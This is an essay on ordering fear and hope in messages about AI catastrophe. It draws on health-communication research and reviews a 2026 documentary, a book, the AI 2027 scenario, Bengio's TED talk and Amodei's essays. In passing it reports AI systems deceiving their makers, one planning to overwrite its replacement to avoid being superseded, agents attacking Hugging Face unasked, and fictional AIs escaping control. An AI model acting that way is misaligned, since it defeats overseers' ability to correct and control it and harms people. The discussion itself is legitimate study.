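For an individual, this splits efficacy into three beliefs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman is 95% sure she can find time to write to her representative (self-efficacy). She thinks a campaign she joins has a 30% chance of winning the regulation it wants (collective efficacy), and that the regulation would have a 50% chance of preventing a catastrophe (response efficacy). Multiplied together, these give about 14%. Making it easier to write, so that her self-efficacy reaches 100%, would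 raise the total only to 15%, while convincing her that the campaign has a 60% chance would double it to about 28%.

Health campaigns usually end on how quick and simple the recommended step is. In her case that would strengthen the one belief she already holds, that the step is easy. An ending about AI would do more good by showing that similar campaigns have won before, or that politicians in both parties already support the measure. Al Gore did something similar when he reminded his audience of the civil rights movement.

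The arithmetic treats her as if she were buying a product. Her own letter will hardly change the campaign's chances, and by that standard almost nobody should vote or march. But people also join campaigns because they are angry, because their friends are going or because they think it is right. Health experiments rarely measure such motives, since few people get a flu jab out of solidarity. This is a reason to expect the EPPM to predict less well when the remedy is collective.

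A message can end hopefully even if the remedy is uncertain, since hope depends on uncertainty. But a campaigner can't honestly offer relief. A student frightened of influenza could walk to the campus health service and be safer the same week, so falling fear was a reasonable response to the message in Shen and Dillard's data. A viewer whose fear of AI falls during a film is no safer at the end of it. The ending has helped if she is calmer because she has seen something worth joining, but Roniger's result on the pause suggests it may have done harm if she is calmer because clever people seem to have the problem under control.

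Health research also tends to start from a danger that people accept. Nobody in the measles, skin-cancer or flu experiments had to be convinced that the disease exists. With AI catastrophe, the first judgement in the EPPM is often the obstacle, as it was for the American households that ignored radon. Trippenbach and colleagues make a related point about *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that mobilised the public. Many of its viewers remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War, but no one has lived through anything like an AI takeover.

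The MMR experiment probably transfers best to AI, because its outcome was activism. If its finding also holds for AI only among people who already find the issue relevant, a hopeful ending would help most with audiences like the one at Harvard and least with the general public. Keller's experiments suggest instead putting the remedy before the threat for people who don't yet follow the advice. A conservative who distrusts regulators might then hear how AI systems would be tested before hearing what the tests are meant to prevent. Engagious recommends the opposite order, and nobody has compared the two.

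A researcher could do so by adding a hope-then-fear article to Roniger's three and counting signatures on a real petition, as Social Change Lab did. If 25% of readers signed after one order and 30% after the other, the experiment would need about 1,250 readers per article, or 5,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Battiston and colleagues have already run an experiment more than twice that size.

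## How AI talks, films and essays order warning and possibility

Nobody has tested whether messages about AI catastrophe work better with fear before hope or hope before fear. A documentary, a book, a scenario with two endings, a talk and an essay, all from 2025 and 2026, order the two in different ways. These examples show what experienced communicators do, but they are much weaker evidence of what works than an experiment would be.

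### A documentary that keeps changing its mood

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, directed by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026. In the film, Roher is about to become a father and asks experts whether this is a good time to have a child. *Does AI spell promise or peril?* (Denerstein, 2026) divides the film into "Doom, optimism, and reflection".

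The warnings of doom come from people such as Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns on the harms of technology. *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review* (Tallerico, 2026) recounts Harris telling Roher that he has friends working on AI risk who don't expect their children to reach high school. Another expert compares people to ants whose hill is in the way of a new road.

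Roher is terrified, and his wife, the film-maker Caroline Lindy, worries that he has become too depressed. He asks whether there is any way to be optimistic. Technology enthusiasts then promise him an end to disease and poverty, and some say there has never been a better time to be born.

The three-part division leaves out some of the emotional shifts. According to *Movie Review*, by the blogger thezvi, a third group of experts follows the optimists and talks about deepfakes, inequality and lost jobs, which brings the dread back. Roher then turns to the race between AI companies and interviews the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A false ending full of hopeful babies follows. In the real ending, Roher tells viewers that the future is up to them and urges them to call their member of Congress and press for an international treaty.

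The film shows how its ending changed. *Movie Review* (Kojder, 2026) describes how Lindy rejects her husband Roher's first ending and pushes him to close on a call to action. The audience therefore sees both a comforting ending and one with a request, and learns why Roher chose the request.

The Center for Humane Technology's web page *The AI Doc* offers viewers who want to do more a report on the laws and design standards the Center wants, and a movement to join. The page resembles the list of suggestions that staff handed out after *The Age of Stupid*, but viewers have to look for the page themselves.

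### Critics who did not believe the hope

Several critics found the optimistic part of the film unconvincing. The reviewer for Screen Daily (2026) thought some of the enthusiasts were giving a sales pitch, and was disappointed that Roher seemed relieved to hear it. Kojder also thought they were selling a fantasy, and wondered why Roher was so quick to believe it.

The enthusiasts mostly argue that earlier technologies made life better, so AI will too. Thezvi points out that this doesn't answer the people who fear extinction, some of whom agree that AI could do a great deal of good. Someone who has just heard that AI might treat people the way people treat ants wants to know what would stop it, and the promise of a cure for cancer doesn't answer that question.

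Even if Roher looks relieved on screen, a sceptical viewer may stay as worried as before. The headline of SLUG Magazine's *My Worries Remain After Watching The AI Doc* (2026) describes that reaction.

TheWrap's *'The AI Doc' Review* (2026) criticizes the order itself. Each side gets a long, unchallenged turn, so the order of speakers can influence what viewers believe. The review describes a film that moves from desperation to hope and ends on a generic lesson that both sides have problems and everyone must do their best.

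Critics were kinder to the call to action. Kojder thought the reassuring interviews didn't amount to much until Lindy demanded a different ending. Film Festival Today's *SXSW Review* (2026) described the film's hope as "tacked on at the end" but welcomed Harris's reminder that people are not yet helpless. In Nonfics' *'The AI Doc' Review*, the critic had seen many documentaries that offer only doom, or that swing to optimism and stop there, and thought they all needed a third act like this one. Even so, neither Kojder nor the Nonfics critic was confident that people would do what Roher asks.

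These reactions fit the distinction between hope that AI will bring benefits and hope that people can prevent a catastrophe. The critics distrusted the first kind more than the second. But they are only a handful of professional reviewers, and some objected to both kinds. In *The AI Doc Review*, Shave called the whole film an "anxious shrug".

Thezvi defends the optimistic part for a different reason. He reads it as an honest record of a frightened man trying to calm down, and thinks viewers learn something useful from how weak the enthusiasts' case is. He also notes that people who fear extinction and people who want AI to develop faster both praised the film, which may mean that viewers took away whichever part they already agreed with.

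### What the audience data can show

On Rotten Tomatoes, 89% of 53 critics' reviews of *The AI Doc* (2026) were favourable, as were 87% of more than 100 ratings from verified ticket-buyers. Viewers' comments suggest that they left with different feelings. One called the film hopeful, another liked how real it was and remained worried about the future, and a third was fairly sure that there was nothing to fear.

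These scores measure whether people liked the film, not what they felt at each point or did afterwards. People who buy a ticket for a documentary about AI are also not typical of the public.

The cinema audience was also small. *The AI Doc* (2026) took $1,271,825 in the United States, about half of it on the opening weekend, according to The Numbers. At an assumed $12 a ticket, that is roughly 106,000 people, not counting home viewers.

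A researcher could use Jacobsen's method to compare how many people wrote to Congress from places near a cinema showing the film with how many wrote from places further away. But the film was available to stream from 14 April, 18 days after it opened, so the comparison would have to cover a short period.

### A book that leaves hope until the last chapter

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares state their conclusion in the title. The first part of the book explains why a superhuman AI would probably pursue goals that nobody chose. The second is a fictional story in which an AI called Sable escapes its makers' control and causes human extinction. The third criticises AI companies' safety plans before proposing a remedy, an international ban on developing more powerful systems.

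The last chapter is called "Where There's Life, There's Hope". Yudkowsky and Soares recall that many people once expected a nuclear war that leaders managed to avoid, and they suggest actions for politicians, journalists and ordinary readers. The book follows the order of a standard fear appeal, but in unusual proportions. The remedy and the hope take up about two of its 14 chapters, whereas the most persuasive HPV messages in Carcioppolo and colleagues' experiment gave threat and remedy equal space.

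The imbalance makes some sense, because most readers need far more persuading about AI than about HPV. But a long argument about the threat may exhaust them before they reach the remedy, and no experiment has measured how many readers finish such a book.

### A scenario whose readers choose the ending

*AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published online in April 2025, is a month-by-month story about a fictional AI company. Late in the story, a leaked memo reveals that the company's newest system is probably deceiving its makers. A committee must decide whether to keep racing against China or slow down, and the reader then chooses which ending to read.

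In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, the AI gains control of the economy and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the company rebuilds its systems so that people can follow their reasoning. Humanity survives and grows rich, although a small group holds a worrying amount of power. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote the fatal ending first, then added the other to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. They presented both as forecasts and did not recommend either.

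Readers can therefore go through the same text in four ways, which produce three kinds of emotional flow:

| What the reader chooses | Emotional flow after the leaked memo |
|---|---|
| Race only | Fear throughout |
| Slowdown only | Fear, then relief |
| Race, then slowdown | Fear, then relief |
| Slowdown, then race | Fear, then relief, then fear |

A story with two endings could be used to test the effect of order, because readers who see both get the same facts whichever ending comes first. A website could choose at random which ending to show first, then ask readers whether they would sign a petition. Letting readers choose the order would prove little, because those who click on the happy ending last may have wanted comfort to begin with.

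The slowdown ending offers relief more than hope, because the danger to human survival passes. It also gives readers no role, because a committee makes the decision that saves everyone.

### Opening on what people could lose or gain

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose research helped create modern AI, began his April 2025 TED talk with a happy memory. His young son was playing with lettered blocks and suddenly managed to read his own name (*Transcript of The Catastrophic Risks of AI*, 2025). Bengio asked the audience to imagine a world without human joy and said he wanted to help them avoid one.

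Then he turns to the threat. He recalls playing with his grandson and trying out ChatGPT in January 2023, when he realised that AI was advancing faster than he had expected. Two months later he signed a letter asking companies to pause for six months, but none did. He admits that many people hear his warnings as one more prediction of the apocalypse. His evidence includes a study in which an AI read that a new version would replace it and planned to overwrite that version with its own code.

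The talk ends with the "safer path" of its title. Bengio proposes what he calls Scientist AI, a system that tries to understand the world without pursuing goals of its own. He also explained it two weeks later in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025). Companies could use Scientist AI to monitor and restrain AI systems that do pursue goals, and he wants governments to regulate them as well. He closes by inviting the audience to join him, but most people can't build a Scientist AI, so his remedy gives them less to do than Roher's advice to call Congress.

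Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, also begins with hope. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei survived an early cancer that would have been untreatable 50 years ago.

He then describes two developments that alarmed him. AI has begun to speed up work on its successors, and in the Hugging Face incident a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

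The rest of the essay is mostly about the remedy. Amodei proposes slowing the development of AI's abilities so that safety work can catch up. He also explains what researchers would do with an extra year or two, which was missing from earlier calls for a pause. His plan has three steps:

1. AI companies let independent evaluators work inside them with access similar to that of employees, which Anthropic promised to do at once.
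2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

The plan becomes less certain as it goes on. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), Amodei admits that the second step would need an exemption from American antitrust law and describes one version of the third as barely possible. Infobae's writer notes that Anthropic's commitment lets others check what the company does but doesn't slow anything down. Amodei's essay also gives ordinary readers nothing to do, because it addresses its requests to companies and governments.

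Bengio and Amodei both move from pleasant to unpleasant feelings and then to a remedy. Bengio opens with something people already have and could lose, which makes the threat feel worse, while Amodei opens with something AI could give them. A reader who wants a cure for a sick parent may see a slowdown as a loss, so Amodei's opening partly undermines his request for one.

His opening may still help him. Roniger's readers found the fearful article less credible than the others, and a speaker who shows that he values AI is harder to dismiss as an enemy of technology. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei uses the same order, moving from biology and medicine to the risks and then to five principles for new laws. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Amodei feels obliged to begin with AI's potential and asserts, without argument, that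 things can turn out well.

Nobody has tested whether opening on AI's benefits makes a warning more or less persuasive. At TED, the day after Bengio's talk, Harris told the audience that people there often dream about what a technology makes possible but think too little about what is probable. In *The Narrow Path*, Harris (2025) says this is how the world failed to prevent the harm from social media.

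### One ten-minute talk in three orders

Suppose a speaker has ten minutes at a public library and wants the audience to support a law on AI. She has written four parts:

- **Threat:** Companies are trying to build AI that outperforms people at almost everything. Nobody knows how to keep control of such a system, and losing control could kill everyone.
- **Evidence:** In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to.
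- **Remedy:** A law could put independent inspectors inside AI companies, with the power to hold back a system until it is safe.
- **Request:** There is a card on every seat. Write to your senator now, and a volunteer will post it.

Each of the three views would give her different advice about order, and the view that content matters most would also change the timings.

| Position | End on hope | End on the threat | Content matters more than order |
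|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | Threat (4 minutes) | Remedy (3) | Evidence (3) |
| Second | Evidence (2) | Request (1) | Threat (2) |
| Third | Remedy (3) | Evidence (2) | Remedy (4) |
| Close | Request (1) | Threat (4) | Request (1) |

Someone who wants to end on hope would frighten the audience first, so that the law comes as an answer to a problem they already feel. The best support for this is the MMR experiment, where fear followed by hope strengthened people's intentions to become activists, an outcome close to writing to a senator. But this worked only for people who already found the issue highly relevant, and Roniger's article that moved from fear to hope did not stand out. Applying the MMR result here also means guessing that hope for a law would move people as hope for a vaccine does.

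A talk that puts the threat last sounds strange, because the audience hears about inspectors before learning what they would inspect. One reason to try it is that in Keller's experiments, people who didn't yet follow health advice were more persuaded when the recommendations came first. In Peinado's experiment, showing the crash last also led to more conversation in the following week. There is some support for putting the request early, as Sandman and Valenti noticed that people read a leaflet more willingly after signing a petition.

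Ending on the threat without repeating the request is a guess about what works, since even Peinado's viewers saw advice on the screen after the crash. A cautious speaker would repeat the request in one sentence at the end, which would bring her talk closer to the usual order than the table suggests.

The third version starts with the attack on Hugging Face because the Engagious groups found a real case persuasive. It spends five minutes on danger and five on what to do about it, the 1:1 ratio that worked best in the HPV messages. The remedy gets the longest slot because adding a statement about efficacy made fear appeals work better across the experiments that Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled. This version assumes that the order of the parts doesn't matter, which is a guess, since no experiment on order has had enough people to justify it. Nobody knows, either, whether the 1:1 ratio suits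 a danger that many people don't yet believe in.

The speaker would do better to choose the order based on her audience than on theory. The evidence slightly favours ending on hope if her listeners already worry about AI, and putting the remedy early if most of them think the danger is science fiction. She can ask for a show of hands before she starts to find out what they think, although people may then feel they have to stand by the view they showed in public.

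She could also test the orders herself by tossing a coin before each talk to choose the order, then counting the cards. To detect a rise from 25% to 30% in the share of listeners who write one, she would need about 1,250 listeners per order. That assumes listeners decide independently, but people in the same room hear the same delivery and see their neighbours writing, so they behave somewhat alike. If their choices had a correlation of just 0.02, audiences of 50 would roughly double the number needed, to about 2,500 per order, or around 100 talks in total. That is possible for a campaign with many speakers, but not for one person with little free time.

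### Whether placing hope last manipulates people

The speaker might feel uneasy about timing her talk to frighten people and then give them hope so that they will pick up a pen.

The case against her is that feelings left over from a story are a poor reason to support a law. If contrast or excitation transfer works as its supporters think, the fright will make the audience more hopeful about the inspectors, although the inspectors are no more likely to succeed. She relies on an effect her listeners haven't noticed and can't easily correct for. Asking them to write the card at once, before the feeling fades, makes this worse.

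In her defence, every talk needs some order, and no order is neutral. Describing a problem before its solution is the easiest order to follow. The talk includes all the facts, and a listener who doubts that the inspectors would work can say so. A speaker who deliberately avoided the clearest or most moving order would be less effective without being more honest.

One test of the order is whether she could explain it to the audience without spoiling the talk. She could safely say, "I left the law until last because I want you to remember it on the way home." Saying "I left the law until last so that you'd forget how unlikely it is to pass" would ruin the talk, because it would reveal that she chose the order to hide something. Roher passes this test better than most. He tells viewers that he is looking for a reason to be optimistic, and the Nonfics critic notes that he acknowledges the film's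 pendulum swings.

The order of a talk can also mislead people even if every sentence is true. If a speaker thinks a law has a 10% chance of passing, but her warm closing leaves the audience thinking it has a 50% chance, she has deceived them. She can avoid this by stating the odds, preferably near the hopeful part.

### What a speaker should do when the odds look poor

Some people who warn about AI think a catastrophe is more likely than not. They have to decide how much of that to tell an audience that may stop listening or give up.

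In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argues against "doomerism", in which he includes both the belief that disaster is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about the risks. He calls the belief in inevitable doom false and self-fulfilling, since people who think nothing can help won't try to prevent disaster. In his November essay he adds that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on people's choices, unlike the fixed odds of a dice roll.

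People who are more worried than Amodei think this kind of advice discourages honesty. Thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objects that Amodei's central message is to take the danger seriously but not say so too plainly. In *Take action*, the campaign group PauseAI instead tells speakers to be bold, leave their caveats for questions and footnotes, and never sound less concerned than they are.

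Amodei's point about self-fulfilling belief is sound, but it applies only to certainty. It is not a reason to hide a pessimistic estimate that action could improve. Someone who argues that pessimism is dangerous also has a motive to sound more hopeful than he is, and listeners who realise this may discount his hope.

PauseAI's advice carries the opposite risk. A speaker who is 60% sure but mentions her doubts only when asked will sound 95% sure to everyone who doesn't ask. The group is right that worried speakers shouldn't pretend to be calm, but by the same standard they shouldn't hide their uncertainty.

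A pessimist can often be both honest and hopeful by describing the difference that action would make. Suppose the library speaker thinks there is an 80% chance of catastrophe without a treaty and a 50% chance with one. She also thinks there is a 20% chance of getting the treaty. Overall, the chance of catastrophe is

(0.2 × 50%) + (0.8 × 80%) = 74%.

If a strong campaign could double the chance of a treaty to 40%, the figure would fall to

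(0.4 × 50%) + (0.6 × 80%) = 68%.

The speaker can honestly tell the audience that the campaign would reduce the danger by six percentage points, which is an enormous benefit if the danger is that everyone dies. That is a reason for hope, but she can't honestly let people leave thinking that everything will probably be all right.

Yudkowsky and Soares also end on hope. They think superhuman AI would almost certainly kill everyone if companies built it soon, but that governments could still prevent companies from building it.

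If the speaker believed that no action would make a difference, she would have nothing to ask of the audience. The honest choice would be to say so or to let somebody else give the talk. Inventing a remedy to cheer people up would be a lie, even if she meant it kindly.

### Grounded hope and reassurance

Grounded hope and reassurance can both leave an audience in a good mood, so a questionnaire about mood won't distinguish them. Hope is grounded when the speaker names the remedy, explains how it would reduce the danger, says who has to carry it out and admits what might stop them. A speaker who only reassures people asks them to worry less without telling them any of this.

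The technology enthusiasts in *The AI Doc* mostly offer reassurance, since they argue from past inventions and don't explain how anyone would control a superhuman system. Bengio proposes Scientist AI as a remedy, but researchers have yet to show that it would work. The ban that Yudkowsky and Soares propose is easy to understand but would need rival governments to cooperate.

Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators is specific enough for others to check, and thezvi has done so. thezvi reports that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them access that fully matches an employee's, partly to protect their secrets. That is disappointing, but nobody could have discovered it if Amodei had only promised that Anthropic would be careful. Amodei comes closer to reassurance when he writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and thezvi can find no explanation of why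 Amodei believes this.

Who is speaking matters too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to go public. He doesn't think the industry should be trusted to regulate itself. A hopeful ending deserves extra scrutiny when the speaker profits from public calm, even if he is sincere. The same plan might be easier to believe from an independent scientist.

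People may not adopt the remedy a message offers. After President Trump rejected Amodei's slowdown and China's leaders dismissed it as Cold War thinking, Alberto concluded in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that it was not going to happen. In his November essay, Amodei could point to some progress, including a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents and a White House accord that supports steps similar to his evaluators. Neither slows development, and a speaker who used his plan as her hopeful ending would have to say so.

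Enthusiasts can fairly reply that if AI really is much safer than its critics think, reassuring people is honest and frightening them is deceptive. A doctor can rightly tell a patient that a lump is harmless because she has examined it and can explain how she knows. Similarly, an optimist who could explain why a superhuman AI would remain under control would help a frightened audience more than any closing music, and would give them good reason to feel relieved.
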